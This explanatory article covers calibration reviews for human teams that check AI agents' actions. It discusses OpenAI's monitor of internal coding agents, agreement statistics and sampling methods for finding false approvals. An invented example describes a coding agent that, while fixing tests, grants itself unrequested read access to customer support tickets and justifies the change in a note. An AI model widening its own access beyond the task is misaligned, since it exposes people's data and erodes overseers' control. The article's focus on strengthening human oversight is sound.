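# Calibration reviews for human AI-safety review teams: rewarding sound judgment without rewarding fast approval

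## What a calibration review is and how it is run

A calibration review is a regular exercise in which people who make the same kind of decision judge the same cases separately, compare their decisions and settle the differences. Call centres hold them so that an agent's score does not depend on which supervisor listened to the call. Exam boards hold similar reviews for students' scripts, and social media platforms hold them for posts that users have reported.

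AI developers have a newer form of this problem. Some of an AI system's outputs and actions go ahead only after a person approves them. A review team approves or rejects each of these, or escalates it to someone with more authority or knowledge. Like examiners, reviewers differ in how much they let through. In a calibration review, the team identifies these differences so that it can settle on one answer and apply it to similar cases.

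### What a review team decides

OpenAI uses an automated monitor and human reviewers to check its internal coding agents, AI systems that write and change software for its staff. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session within 30 minutes of its end. It looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or with internal rules, assigns suspicious cases a category and a severity level, and alerts human teams. In the five months before the March 2026 disclosure, it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. Members of the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed these conversations. No real conversation reached the highest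 severity level in that period.

Reviewers in this pipeline see a case after the agent has acted, so for them, approving means closing an alert as harmless. OpenAI expects that faster monitoring could eventually allow the check to happen before the agent acts. However good the reviewers are, they can judge only what the monitor passes on, which is very little of the traffic. Moderate alerts came to at most about one session in ten thousand. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses something in open-ended real use.

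A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through a case that the reviewer should have rejected or escalated, and a false rejection stops a case that the reviewer should have approved. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable cases that a reviewer approves, and it can be high even when the reviewer's overall accuracy is high. If 10 cases in 1,000 are unacceptable and a reviewer approves everything, the reviewer is right 99% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%.

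A reviewer's decision threshold is the probability of harm above which they stop approving. A sensible threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that the case is harmful, A the loss from a false approval and R the loss from a false rejection. Approving has an expected loss of p × A, and rejecting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × R. These are equal when p = R / (A + R), which gives the threshold. If a false approval is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. An easy escalation route lowers it further, because the reviewer can then decline to approve without incurring the full loss of a rejection. Hardly any reviewers do this calculation, but they all act as if they had a threshold, and two reviewers with thresholds of 2% and 15% will disagree on many cases even when they assign the same probabilities of harm.

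Nearly every approval accepts some risk, which is fine as long as someone records it. Silent risk acceptance is an approval that accepts a known or suspected risk without recording the risk, the reason for accepting it or who is responsible for it. It differs from a false approval because the decision may well have been correct. But without a record, colleagues can't check the decision or notice that the team has accepted the same risk repeatedly.

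### Bias, noise and the other meaning of "calibration"

Two review teams can have the same miss rate but make different kinds of error. In this example, each team has three reviewers, and every reviewer judges the same ten unacceptable cases and approves four of them, a miss rate of 40%. In the lax team, all three reviewers approve the same four cases. This is bias, meaning the whole team is too lenient (or, in other teams, too strict). In the scattered team, the reviewers' approvals overlap little. Their errors show noise, because reviewers differ on the same case and the outcome depends on which of them gets it.

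The two teams also need different remedies. If the scattered team's twelve approvals are spread evenly across the ten cases, only two cases get two approvals, so a majority vote cuts the misses from four to two. A majority vote in the lax team still approves four. The lax team also has nothing to discuss when it compares decisions, because its reviewers agree on every case.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest applies this distinction when it checks its content moderators. Pinterest measures consistency with kappa, a score for agreement beyond what chance would produce, and correctness against a reference set of cases labelled by subject experts. Low consistency points to an ambiguous policy or poor training. High consistency with low correctness means that the moderators are all making the same mistake and need retraining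 on the point they have misunderstood. The same diagnosis should apply directly to AI review if the team has a reference set it can trust.

Qualified reviewers can disagree widely. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training used the same criteria to judge whether 40 AI-generated data analyses contained major methodological errors. Three reviewers judged each analysis, and their average pairwise agreement was 0.30 on a scale (Gwet's AC1) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

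Some noise in a team's judgments comes from the consistent habits of individual reviewers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts on five-point scales. The most lenient psychiatrist's scores averaged over half a point higher than the strictest's. When the two rated the same item, the lenient psychiatrist gave the higher score 52% of the time and the strict one did 15% of the time. Such leniency is one person's bias, but it creates noise across the team because users whose cases go to the lenient psychiatrist get a different standard.

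"Calibration" also has an older statistical meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in ten of the cases that a reviewer rates as 10% likely to be harmful should turn out to be harmful. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) specifies that it uses the word for agreement with human labels, not for the accuracy of confidence scores. One kind of calibration doesn't guarantee the other. A reviewer whose probabilities are accurate may still approve cases with a 15% chance of harm when the team's limit is 5%, and a team that agrees on every verdict may be bad at estimating how likely harm is. A calibration review aims first at a shared standard, but it can also check statistical calibration if it collects reviewers' probabilities.

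### One cycle, step by step

The cycle begins with choosing cases. In same-case sampling, several reviewers judge the same random sample of live cases without seeing each other's decisions. For example, in the human audit for *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), a paper on checking decisions against written rules, three reviewers independently examined each of 400 items drawn at random from a pool of 6,913.

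Random sampling gives unbiased rates, but it wastes effort when bad cases are rare. If one live case in 200 is unacceptable, a random sample of 40 has only an 18% chance of containing any. So teams often add harder cases on purpose. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* reports relabelling 234 items, mostly ones an automated judge had flagged, because people could reasonably contest those verdicts. Of the 234, 148 (63%) were false alarms. That result is useful for repairing the judge, but it doesn't estimate the error rate across all traffic because the items were hand-picked. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues describe a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to the existing reference set, and experts then label the items with the lowest estimates. Teams can also use planted cases, which are test cases with known right answers that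 are put into the normal queue unannounced.

The sample has to include cases that a person or an automated system has already passed. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes the practice at Recidiviz, a nonprofit that makes software for prisons and probation services. Its staff read every AI output during the early phases of a rollout, and later read 10%, including everything flagged. After full release they still read every output rated bad or partly bad, plus a sample of those rated good. False approvals can only turn up in the sample of outputs rated good. A safety team that calibrates only on alerts and rejections will therefore learn almost nothing about its miss rate, even though it will learn a lot about its false rejections.

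Next, the organiser hides colleagues' decisions, the original decision in the live queue and any AI verdict, because each could hint at the expected answer. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two doctoral students reviewed the same 300 software test cases in separate random orders, without seeing which method had produced a case, what the program did with it or how the other student had judged it. Separate orders make it less likely that both reviewers will judge the hardest cases while tired and make matching mistakes that look like agreement.

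Hiding the AI verdict is harder in a pipeline like OpenAI's, where a case reaches a person because a monitor found it suspicious. Removing the severity level from the screen does not help much if every case in the sample is an alert. The organiser has to mix in sessions that raised no alert, so that reviewers cannot infer the verdict from a case being in the sample.

Some review tools do the opposite and show the machine's opinion first. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation tool for public-sector AI applications that shows reviewers an AI judge's label and highlighted passages before they choose their own label. Reviewers must pick from the full list of labels and cannot just click to accept, a rule meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. That rule may help a little, and showing the AI judge's opinion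 first saves effort, but it is a poor way to test reviewers because, when a reviewer agrees with the AI judge, nobody can tell whether the reviewer would have reached the same label alone. Tan and colleagues say that using several annotators per case would make a stronger setup.

Each reviewer then submits a decision, the reason for it and a confidence level, best given as a probability that the case is harmful. The reason matters because reviewers can reach the same verdict while reading the rule differently. In an example from Testlio, a software-testing company, two testers both score a chatbot's answer as safe but only partly correct. One has noticed a missing eligibility requirement, and the other dislikes the tone. They will probably disagree on the next answer that leaves out a requirement but has a pleasant tone.

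A calibration review asks reviewers to state their confidence because decision speed and revision rates, which the software already logs, can be poor signs of expertise. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) tried to infer expertise from these signals, using six months of logs from 483 reviewers of an AI accounting system. They built a profile that rewarded fast, consistent reviewers who seldom revised their own work. Among reviewers who seldom revised, one group had 99.2% of its corrections survive, meaning that no other reviewer overturned them, while another had only 5.2% survive. Yet the second group scored higher on the profile, at 76.2 against 70.1. The survival gap partly reflects Sinha and Pandey's choice to split the groups at 85% survival, and both of them work for a company, Docyt. Still, the profile failed to distinguish quick experts from quick guessers. The same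 failure is plausible in safety review, where a fast approval is even easier to produce.

All of this must be final, with no edits allowed, before anyone discusses the case, partly because a second opinion adds less when reviewers make the same errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of unacceptable cases. The chance that both miss a given one is m² + ρm(1 − m), where m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), both miss 4%. If one reviewer simply follows the other (ρ = 1), both miss 20%, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Real pairs fall in between because some cases are hard for everyone, and discussing a case before judging it raises ρ.

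Annenberg School for Communication's *Working in Groups Can Help Republicans and Democrats Agree* reports an experiment by Centola and Guilbeault in which over 600 participants of diverse political views classified controversial social media content. People who worked in groups reached near-perfect agreement, while those who worked alone reached 38%. Group work may therefore help produce a consistent policy, but the agreement is very weak evidence that the answers are right, because a group can converge on a lenient reading as easily as on a strict one. An organiser who wants to know how much reviewers differ has to measure it before they meet.

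In paired review, two people judge the same case independently, then discuss it where they differ. In countersignature, a colleague checks a decision that someone has already signed. This is an easier task, because the colleague only has to decide whether anything is bad enough to overrule the signer. The colleague is also likely to miss whatever the signer overlooked, since a signed decision suggests that there is nothing to find. Countersignature takes less time and does catch slips, but it cannot show how often two people would have disagreed independently.

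Once the judgments are in, the organiser compares them case by case and looks for disagreements. Kaizo's *QA Calibration*, a vendor's guide for customer-service teams, advises starting the meeting with the criteria on which scores differed most and covering only two or three conversations per session. This is practical advice, not evidence that the method works, but it does focus the limited meeting time on disagreements. Cases on which everyone agreed should get some attention too, because a team whose members are all too lax would not otherwise find out. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, the cases sent for adjudication included 25 on which the two students disagreed and 24 from a 10% check of agreed cases with no other warning sign.

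Discussion settles many disagreements, usually because one reviewer saw something the other missed. When it fails, somebody has to decide. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, two annotators discuss a case and refer it to a senior researcher if they still disagree. At a later stage of the project, three workers vote, and the senior researcher decides only when all three differ, which happened in 152 of 3,600 instances. The resulting decision, called the adjudicated answer, serves as the reference from then on, though the people who made it can be wrong.

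Adjudicators should not settle a disagreement by choosing a score halfway between the two. Jafari and colleagues found that the widest gap between their psychiatrists came from a difference in principle. One expert gave a good mark for boundaries only if the AI explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that the lenient expert rated 4 for boundaries, the strict expert rated 163 at 2. Averaging those scores to 3 would apply a standard that neither expert holds. In such a case, the team needs a ruling on whether the reminder is compulsory. That is a policy decision, and it may belong to someone above the review team.

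The ruling then goes into the record with the facts of the case, the verdicts before discussion, the reasons for the ruling, and the version of the policy that applied. Pinterest ties every label to a fixed version of its policy so that a later rule change does not turn old correct decisions into errors. If the ruling is to approve despite a known risk, the record also includes the risk and the name of the person accountable for it. The recorded case can serve as precedent for similar ones. If reviewers disagreed because a rule was loosely worded, somebody rewrites the rule.

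The last step is feedback. Each reviewer sees their own decisions beside the adjudicated answers, with the reasons, and over enough cases can also see whether their 10% estimates come true about a tenth of the time. Without this step, the exercise measures reviewers without teaching them anything. Time on the job may not replace it. Sinha and Pandey found that corrections survived at nearly the same rate, between 98.5% and 99.4%, from a reviewer's first week to beyond the sixteenth. They conclude that good judgment of one's own knowledge is a stable trait. But the rates were so close to 100% from the start that any improvement would be hard to see.

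### An invented case

An invented case illustrates the whole cycle. An engineer asks a coding agent to repair a set of failing tests. The agent proposes a change that repairs them but also gives its own account permission to read a folder of customer support tickets. It explains in a note that the tests need realistic sample data. Nobody had asked for wider access. The team's written rule is to stop any change with at least a 5% probability of serious harm.

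On Tuesday the case comes up in the live queue and Tomasz approves it without comment. On Thursday it turns up in the random sample. Ines and Ruth judge it without seeing his approval, and Tomasz fills in the longer calibration form.

| Reviewer | Decision | Probability of harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Approve | 2% | The tests do need sample data |
| Tomasz | Approve | 10% | Access is read-only and easy to withdraw |
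| Ruth | Escalate | 10% | The agent widened its own access unasked |

The change would pass a vote two to one, but the reviewers' probabilities show why they disagreed. Ruth rejected the change and Tomasz approved it, though they gave similar estimates of the risk, so they differ on how much risk is acceptable. Ines also approved it, but her reasons are incompatible with Tomasz's, and his own estimate was high enough that he should have stopped the change.

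In the discussion, Ruth mentions that some tickets have scanned identity documents attached. Ines, who had not opened the folder, raises her estimate. Tomasz keeps his view, arguing that the team can withdraw the permission in a minute. Ruth replies that this would not undo whatever the agent had already read. They do not agree, so a senior reviewer decides that the case should have gone to the owner of the ticket data, and writes down why. Any change that widens an agent's own access beyond the request goes to the data's owner, even if the access is read-only, unless the requester asked for that access in writing.

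Tuesday's decision was therefore a false approval, and the first step is to withdraw the permission. If Tomasz already suspected a 10% risk on Tuesday, it was also a silent risk acceptance, because the live queue records only the word "approved". Ines and Tomasz need different feedback, which a bare score of "incorrect" for both would not have given them. Ines needs to look at what a permission covers before she estimates anything. Tomasz reads cases well but needs to apply the team's threshold instead of his own.

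If the data owner had looked at the change, accepted the risk for a week, and recorded a name and an end date, the agent would have kept its access and nobody would have done anything wrong.

### What direct evidence exists

Nobody appears to have published a trial of calibration reviews inside an AI developer's safety review team, so there is no public comparison of false approvals between a team that uses them and one that doesn't. Developers may well run such reviews, and may even have measured their effects.

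The closest match to the cycle above comes from mental health research. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, trained seven graduate students in clinical psychology to score AI responses to people seeking support. The students scored a set of responses independently, attended a structured workshop on their disagreements, and then scored again independently. The researchers compared each student's answers in both rounds with those of a three-expert panel. Based on the second round, they kept six students, who matched the experts 78.8% of the time, and dropped the seventh for quality control. Onboarding and workshops together took only 15 of the project's 218 paid hours.

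This is weak evidence for the workshop. The 78.8% excludes the student whom the researchers dropped. No comparison group scored twice without a workshop, so practice alone could explain any gain between the rounds. According to the paper's appendix, the rounds used different sets of cases, so an easier second set could also explain a gain. The experts who supplied the reference answers also wrote the scoring scheme and the training material. A high match rate therefore suggests that students learned to apply the experts' reading, which is the purpose of a calibration review, but it does not show that the reading was right. The students were also labelling text for research, with no queue to clear and no engineer waiting for an approval.

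In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session, with practice ratings and group discussion of discrepancies, before rating AI responses. Agreement afterwards was poor on all eight scales. Across the scales combined, only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from the raters and measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide than about those on attention-deficit disorder, which is a concern for safety teams because they most need agreement on high-risk responses. The study has no ratings from before the session, so it cannot show whether the session helped, and agreement might have been worse without it. Jafari and colleagues doubt that a longer session would have solved the problem. They argue that it might have made the ratings more consistent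 on the surface, but their interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had understood the instructions and disagreed about what good care looks like.

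## What agreement between reviewers can and cannot measure

In a calibration review, two reviewers decide the same cases, and the simplest measure is how often they agree. That rate is easy to track from month to month, but it is a poor guide to whether reviewers stop harmful cases, especially when nearly every case in the queue is fine.

### Four reviewers and 1,000 outputs

Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs and, for now, that it knows which 20 are unacceptable. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B rejects 16 of the 20 and wrongly rejects 30 of the 980 acceptable ones. Reviewer C makes the same decision as B on every output. Reviewer D makes as many errors of each kind as B, but D's errors are unrelated to B's.

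| Reviewer | Unacceptable outputs approved | Acceptable outputs rejected | Accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% | 100% |
| B, C and D (each) | 4 of 20 | 30 of 980 | 96.6% | 20% |

A has the best accuracy without reviewing anything. A and B agree on 95.4% of cases, which are the 950 acceptable outputs that B approves and the four unacceptable ones that B misses.

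Kappa, the score that Pinterest uses for its moderators' consistency, is meant to discount the part of this that chance would produce. The statistician and psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Cohen calculated p_e from each reviewer's own approval rate. If two reviewers independently approve shares a and b of the cases, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

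A approves 100% and B approves 95.4%, so p_e is 0.954, the same as the observed agreement, and kappa is 0. Kappa is 0 whenever one reviewer gives every case the same answer and the other doesn't. If A rejected all 1,000 outputs, A and B would agree on only 4.6% of them, and kappa would still be 0.

A team that chose its pairs by kappa would choose B and C, who have a kappa of 1, the highest possible, but both approve the same four unacceptable outputs. B and D agree on about 93.5% of cases, against 91.2% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.26. But if the team stops every output that either reviewer in a pair rejects, B and D miss 0.8 of the 20 unacceptable outputs on average, while B and C miss four. B and D also make about 59 false rejections, compared with 30 for B and C.

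### Why kappa drops when one answer dominates

When nearly all the answers are the same, p_e is close to 1, and kappa becomes one small number divided by another. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, gives an example in its guide to these statistics. Two reviewers judge 50 conference papers and agree on 35, for a kappa of 0.405. If both had rejected ten of the papers they both accepted, they would still agree on 35, but kappa would fall to about 0.22.

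The effect is large in a safety queue. If B and D kept the same error rates but judged a set in which half of the outputs were unacceptable, their raw agreement would fall from 93.5% to 81%, while their kappa would rise from 0.26 to 0.61. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on this paradox, sets the danger threshold at one answer applying to more than 60% of cases. In the 1,000-output example, 98% of the outputs are acceptable.

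Kappa also becomes unstable when it depends on a handful of rare answers. In *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), two people checked 400 machine-made annotations of AI training experiments. For one type of label, they agreed on 399 of the 400, and kappa was 0.799. Both rejected the same two records, and they disagreed on a third. If they had also disagreed on one of the first two, kappa would have been about 0.50.

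*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed for all 14 models. When raters agree on every item, kappa is 1, unless every score is identical, in which case it is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The 0.00 must therefore stand for "undefined", but a reader could easily take it to mean "no better than chance".

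Statisticians disagree about whether any of this is a fault. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa estimates chance agreement badly when a trait is very rare or very common. He shows that if two raters do better than guessing and are equally accurate on cases with and without the trait, kappa peaks when half the cases have the trait and falls to 0 at either extreme. But *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kraemer and colleagues, who held that high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the cases are all much alike.

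For safety review, Kraemer's side has the stronger argument. Gwet illustrates the paradox with two raters who classify 125 people as positive or negative. They agree on 118 positives, so raw agreement is 94.4%, yet a close relative of kappa comes out slightly below zero. Gwet considers this counterintuitive, but the raters gave seven negative ratings between them and never gave one to the same person. If "negative" meant "reject", they would never have rejected the same case, and a score near zero would be a fair warning.

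### What AC1 changes and what it hides

Gwet's alternative, AC1, keeps the form of kappa and replaces the chance term. He assumes that chance agreement arises only when at least one rater is guessing. A guess between two answers matches the other rater's answer half the time. To estimate how often raters guess, Gwet looks at how evenly they spread their answers. If p is the average share of cases that the two raters reject, his estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Multiplying by one half gives

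p_e = 2p(1 − p)

which can never exceed 0.5. A rejects nothing and B rejects 4.6%, so p is 0.023, p_e is about 0.045, and AC1 is 0.95.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Unacceptable outputs that both approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95.4% | 0 | 0.95 | 4 |
| B and C | 100% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B and D | 93.5% | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.8 on average |

AC1 is slightly higher for A and B than for B and D, even though A isn't reviewing and B and D both are. Two reviewers who each approved everything would get an AC1 of 1, the maximum. These scores are misleading because Gwet explicitly assumes that any rating that isn't a guess is correct. A never guesses, but is wrong about all 20 unacceptable outputs.

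The chance term is always an assumption of this kind. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes chance agreement separately. Its value depends on which model of careless rating the statistician picks. Another coefficient, PABAK, fixes chance agreement at 0.5, which would give A and B a score of 0.91.

AC1 is a steadier measure than kappa of whether two people usually choose the same label. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. In clinical interviews for schizoid personality disorder, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* found that four pairs of raters agreed 88% to 100% of the time, with kappas from 0.565 to 1 and AC1 scores from 0.757 to 1. But a safety team needs to know, more narrowly, whether its reviewers recognise the rare case that should not go through.

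*AnyGroundBench* (2026), which presents a set of test videos for AI models, shows how AC1, though steadier, can be too reassuring. The paper uses AC1 because most of its quality checks ended in "acceptable". A second annotator agreed with the original check 91% of the time, for an AC1 of 0.879, and the paper concludes that the checks are highly reliable. Neither figure measures how often both people judged the same item unacceptable.

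The paper also labels its AC1 scores "substantial" and "near-perfect", using a scale that Landis and Koch published for kappa in 1977. On that scale, A and B would count as "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the scale inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 and kappa are not comparable.

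A team can avoid much of this by calculating agreement on a set with plenty of unacceptable cases. In Scale AI's simulations, the rival coefficients gave similar values on balanced sets but diverged on skewed ones. In the running example, with half of the outputs unacceptable, AC1 drops to 0.38 for A and B and is 0.63 for B and D, so the right pair scores higher. But reviewers who notice that half of the cases are bad will probably become more suspicious than they are in the live queue.

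B and C get perfect agreement scores whatever the mix of cases, even a balanced one, because no agreement coefficient uses the right answers. Only a reference set or an adjudicated answer can reveal their four shared misses, and only if the people who supplied it don't tend to miss the same things.

### Seeing the risk and accepting the risk

A team that has the right answers can count misses, but the count combines two causes. In the invented case of the coding agent, Ines approved because she had not seen the risk, while Tomasz saw it and approved anyway. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each cause.

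In this model every case leaves the reviewer with an impression of how risky it is. Unacceptable cases leave stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so some harmless cases look worse than some harmful ones. The reviewer rejects everything above a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the two groups are, and the threshold is where the reviewer puts the cut-off. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, then

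d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of unacceptable cases that the reviewer rejects, F is the share of acceptable cases that the reviewer rejects, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. (Doctors, and Gwet, use "sensitivity" for H alone.) For B, H is 0.80 and F is 0.031, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.87, or about 2.7.

Suppose two more reviewers can tell good cases from bad exactly as well as B can, but use different cut-offs.

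| Threshold, with d′ of 2.7 throughout | Unacceptable outputs approved | Acceptable outputs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 10 of 20 | 3 of 980 | 98.7% |
| B's | 4 of 20 | 30 of 980 | 96.6% |
| Strict | 1 of 20 | 140 of 980 | 85.9% |

The lax reviewer has the highest accuracy so far but lets through half of the unacceptable outputs. Like Tomasz, this reviewer needs to apply the team's threshold. A reviewer with a low d′ needs training, more time, or better information about each case. Telling that reviewer to be stricter would reduce misses but add many false rejections. Which of the three thresholds is best depends on how bad each kind of error is.

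Reviewer A's decisions can't be used to estimate d′. The log would look the same whether A can't recognise harm, isn't reading the cases, or recognises harm and tolerates it. The probabilities that reviewers state in a calibration review help distinguish these explanations. If A rates the unacceptable outputs as riskier than the others, A can tell them apart and the problem is A's threshold.

These estimates need more bad cases than most teams have. B caught 16 of 20 bad cases (80%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. If we treat B's false rejection rate as exact, d′ could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.5, which is too wide a range for ranking colleagues. The bell curves are also an assumption, and 20 cases are far too few to test it.

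### How many approvals to check

In live work, the team doesn't know in advance which 20 outputs are unacceptable and has to look for them. A senior colleague can easily read all 46 of B's rejections and will find all 30 false ones. This check misses the four false approvals, because they are among the 954 outputs B approved.

Suppose the senior colleague checks a random 100 of those approvals and recognises every bad one. Each of the four misses has an 854 in 954 chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the check finds none of them is about 0.895⁴, or 64%. For A, who approved all 20, the same check finds nothing about 12% of the time. Because B made fewer false approvals, the team would have to check about 500 of B's approvals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with about 140 of A's.

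A clean check still sets a limit. If a share q of approvals is bad, the chance that n random ones are all good is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving gives q of roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n checks with no bad case, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After 100 clean checks the limit is 3%. Getting it down to 0.5% takes 600 clean checks, and 0.1% takes 3,000. If the check finds one bad case, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and if it finds two, about 6.3. (The rule assumes a large pool. When the sample covers a good part of the pool, the true limit is lower.)

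The 3% limit applies to B's approvals, whereas the miss rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that B approved. Three per cent of B's 954 approvals is about 29 cases. B caught 16 unacceptable outputs, so if there were 29 more among the approvals, B missed 29 of 45. After 100 clean checks, B's miss rate could therefore be anything from zero to almost two thirds.

Repeating small checks improves the chance of finding a false approval. If B's work stays the same and the team draws a new sample of 100 from each batch of 954 approvals, the team has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false approval over seven batches. By then, the false approvals missed in earlier batches will already have gone through.

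All of this assumes that the person checking judges every case correctly. If C checked B's 954 approvals, C would find no errors, because C agrees with B on every one. D would catch about three of the four mistaken approvals but would also object to about 29 acceptable outputs. Nine in ten of D's objections would therefore be false alarms, and someone would have to adjudicate every objection.

### Checking risky cases more often

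A team with 100 checks is more likely to find a miss if it focuses them on the kinds of approvals where misses are likely. Suppose 100 of B's 954 approvals involve an agent that changes its own permissions, and three of the four misses are among those 100. The other 854 approvals contain one. If the team checks 60 of the permission changes and 40 of the rest, the chance of finding at least one miss rises from 36% to 94%.

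The sample now over-represents permission changes, so the team has to weight the results. Each permission change it checked represents 100/60, or about 1.7 approvals, and each of the others represents 854/40, or about 21. If the check finds two false approvals, both in permission changes, the estimate is 2 × 100/60, or about 3.3 false approvals among all 954. Without weights, the team would estimate 2% of 954, or about 19.

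The weights correct the average, but they can't replace information that the team never collected. Although all 40 of the ordinary approvals checked were sound, that group could still contain about 60 false approvals. If one of the 40 had been false, the estimate would have risen by 21. Oversampling is a good way to find mistakes where the team already worries about them, but it does little to show that other areas are safe, so the ordinary group needs a decent sample of its own.

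### Human audits in recent AI papers

The most complete recent example is *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI model to grade mathematical proofs written by other models. The grader reviewed each proof eight times, and one objection was enough to reject it. To find out how often this went wrong, the researchers had mathematicians with doctorates or similar training check 600 proofs. The researchers sampled about equally from proofs with eight clean reviews, with seven, with one to six and with none, and recorded each proof's chance of selection so that they could weight the results. The mathematicians had a reference solution and could not see the grader's verdict. One labelled all 600 proofs, a second independently labelled 180, and a third settled the disagreements.

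After weighting, 8.7% of the answers that the grader accepted were wrong, and 18.1% of those it rejected were right. A plain average over the three rejected groups would have put the second figure at 31%, because it would have given too much weight to answers with exactly one objection. Such answers made up only 8% of the whole, but people accepted 68% of them.

Fang and colleagues call these the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates. Their false-acceptance rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, whereas the miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. About half of the answers in their data were wrong, so the two rates are close, at 8.7% and about 7%. In a safety queue they can differ widely. By their definition, B's false-acceptance rate is 4 in 954, or 0.4%, while B's miss rate is 20%. A's false-acceptance rate is 2%, and A's miss rate is 100%. Anyone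 who quotes a false-acceptance rate for a review team should state its denominator.

The published groups also show how changing the threshold affects the same grader. The rates below follow from each group's share of the answers and how often people accepted its answers.

| Clean reviews needed for acceptance | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 (the rule in use) | 7% | 21% |
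| At least 7 | 12% | 10% |
| At least 1 | 40% | 2% |

The value of d′ stays between 2.3 and 2.5 in all three rows, so the grader's ability to tell good proofs from bad hardly changes. The rule for combining its eight reviews affects whether it tends to accept bad proofs or reject good ones. A human team makes the same kind of tradeoff when it requires two approvals or lets any one reviewer block a case.

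Fang and colleagues' figures need some caution. The caption of their results table still contains an instruction on how to report the numbers, apparently left over from a draft, although the overall rates roughly match what the separate groups imply. The results by subject are too imprecise to rank the subjects. In differential geometry, for example, the false-acceptance rate was 11.4%, with an interval from 5.6% to 19.2%. The method should carry over to AI review more easily than the error rates, because an agent's request for wider access usually lacks the reference solution that a proof has.

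The two mathematicians agreed on 89.4% of the 180 shared answers, with a kappa of 0.771. But when both rejected an answer, they picked the same step as its first error only 52.8% of the time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for individual criticisms in reviews of 82 scientific papers. Criticisms from two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped by about 3%, and those from two AI reviewers by 21%. More overlap makes reviewers look more consistent, but it also means the second reviewer adds less.

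Zheng and colleagues ran a simpler audit on a plain random sample of 400 records. After adjudication, people accepted 97.5% to 99.5% of the labels, depending on the type. The checkers saw each label, and for quality judgments the machine's reasons, before deciding whether to accept it, which makes it easier to accept a label than to reject it. A third person looked only at disagreements, so a wrong label that both checkers accepted stayed accepted. The sample also included only decisions that the software had already identified, so, as the paper acknowledges, it can't show how many the software overlooked.

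In *Arya Forge*, a paper on training data for financial AI, Bhatnagar and Marla (2026) had two AI agents built on the same model judge 200 records separately. The agents agreed on 80% to 91% of the records, depending on the question, with kappas from 0.573 to 0.832. Bhatnagar and Marla warn in the caption above those figures that "agreement is not accuracy", and write elsewhere that two such agents can agree and still be wrong.

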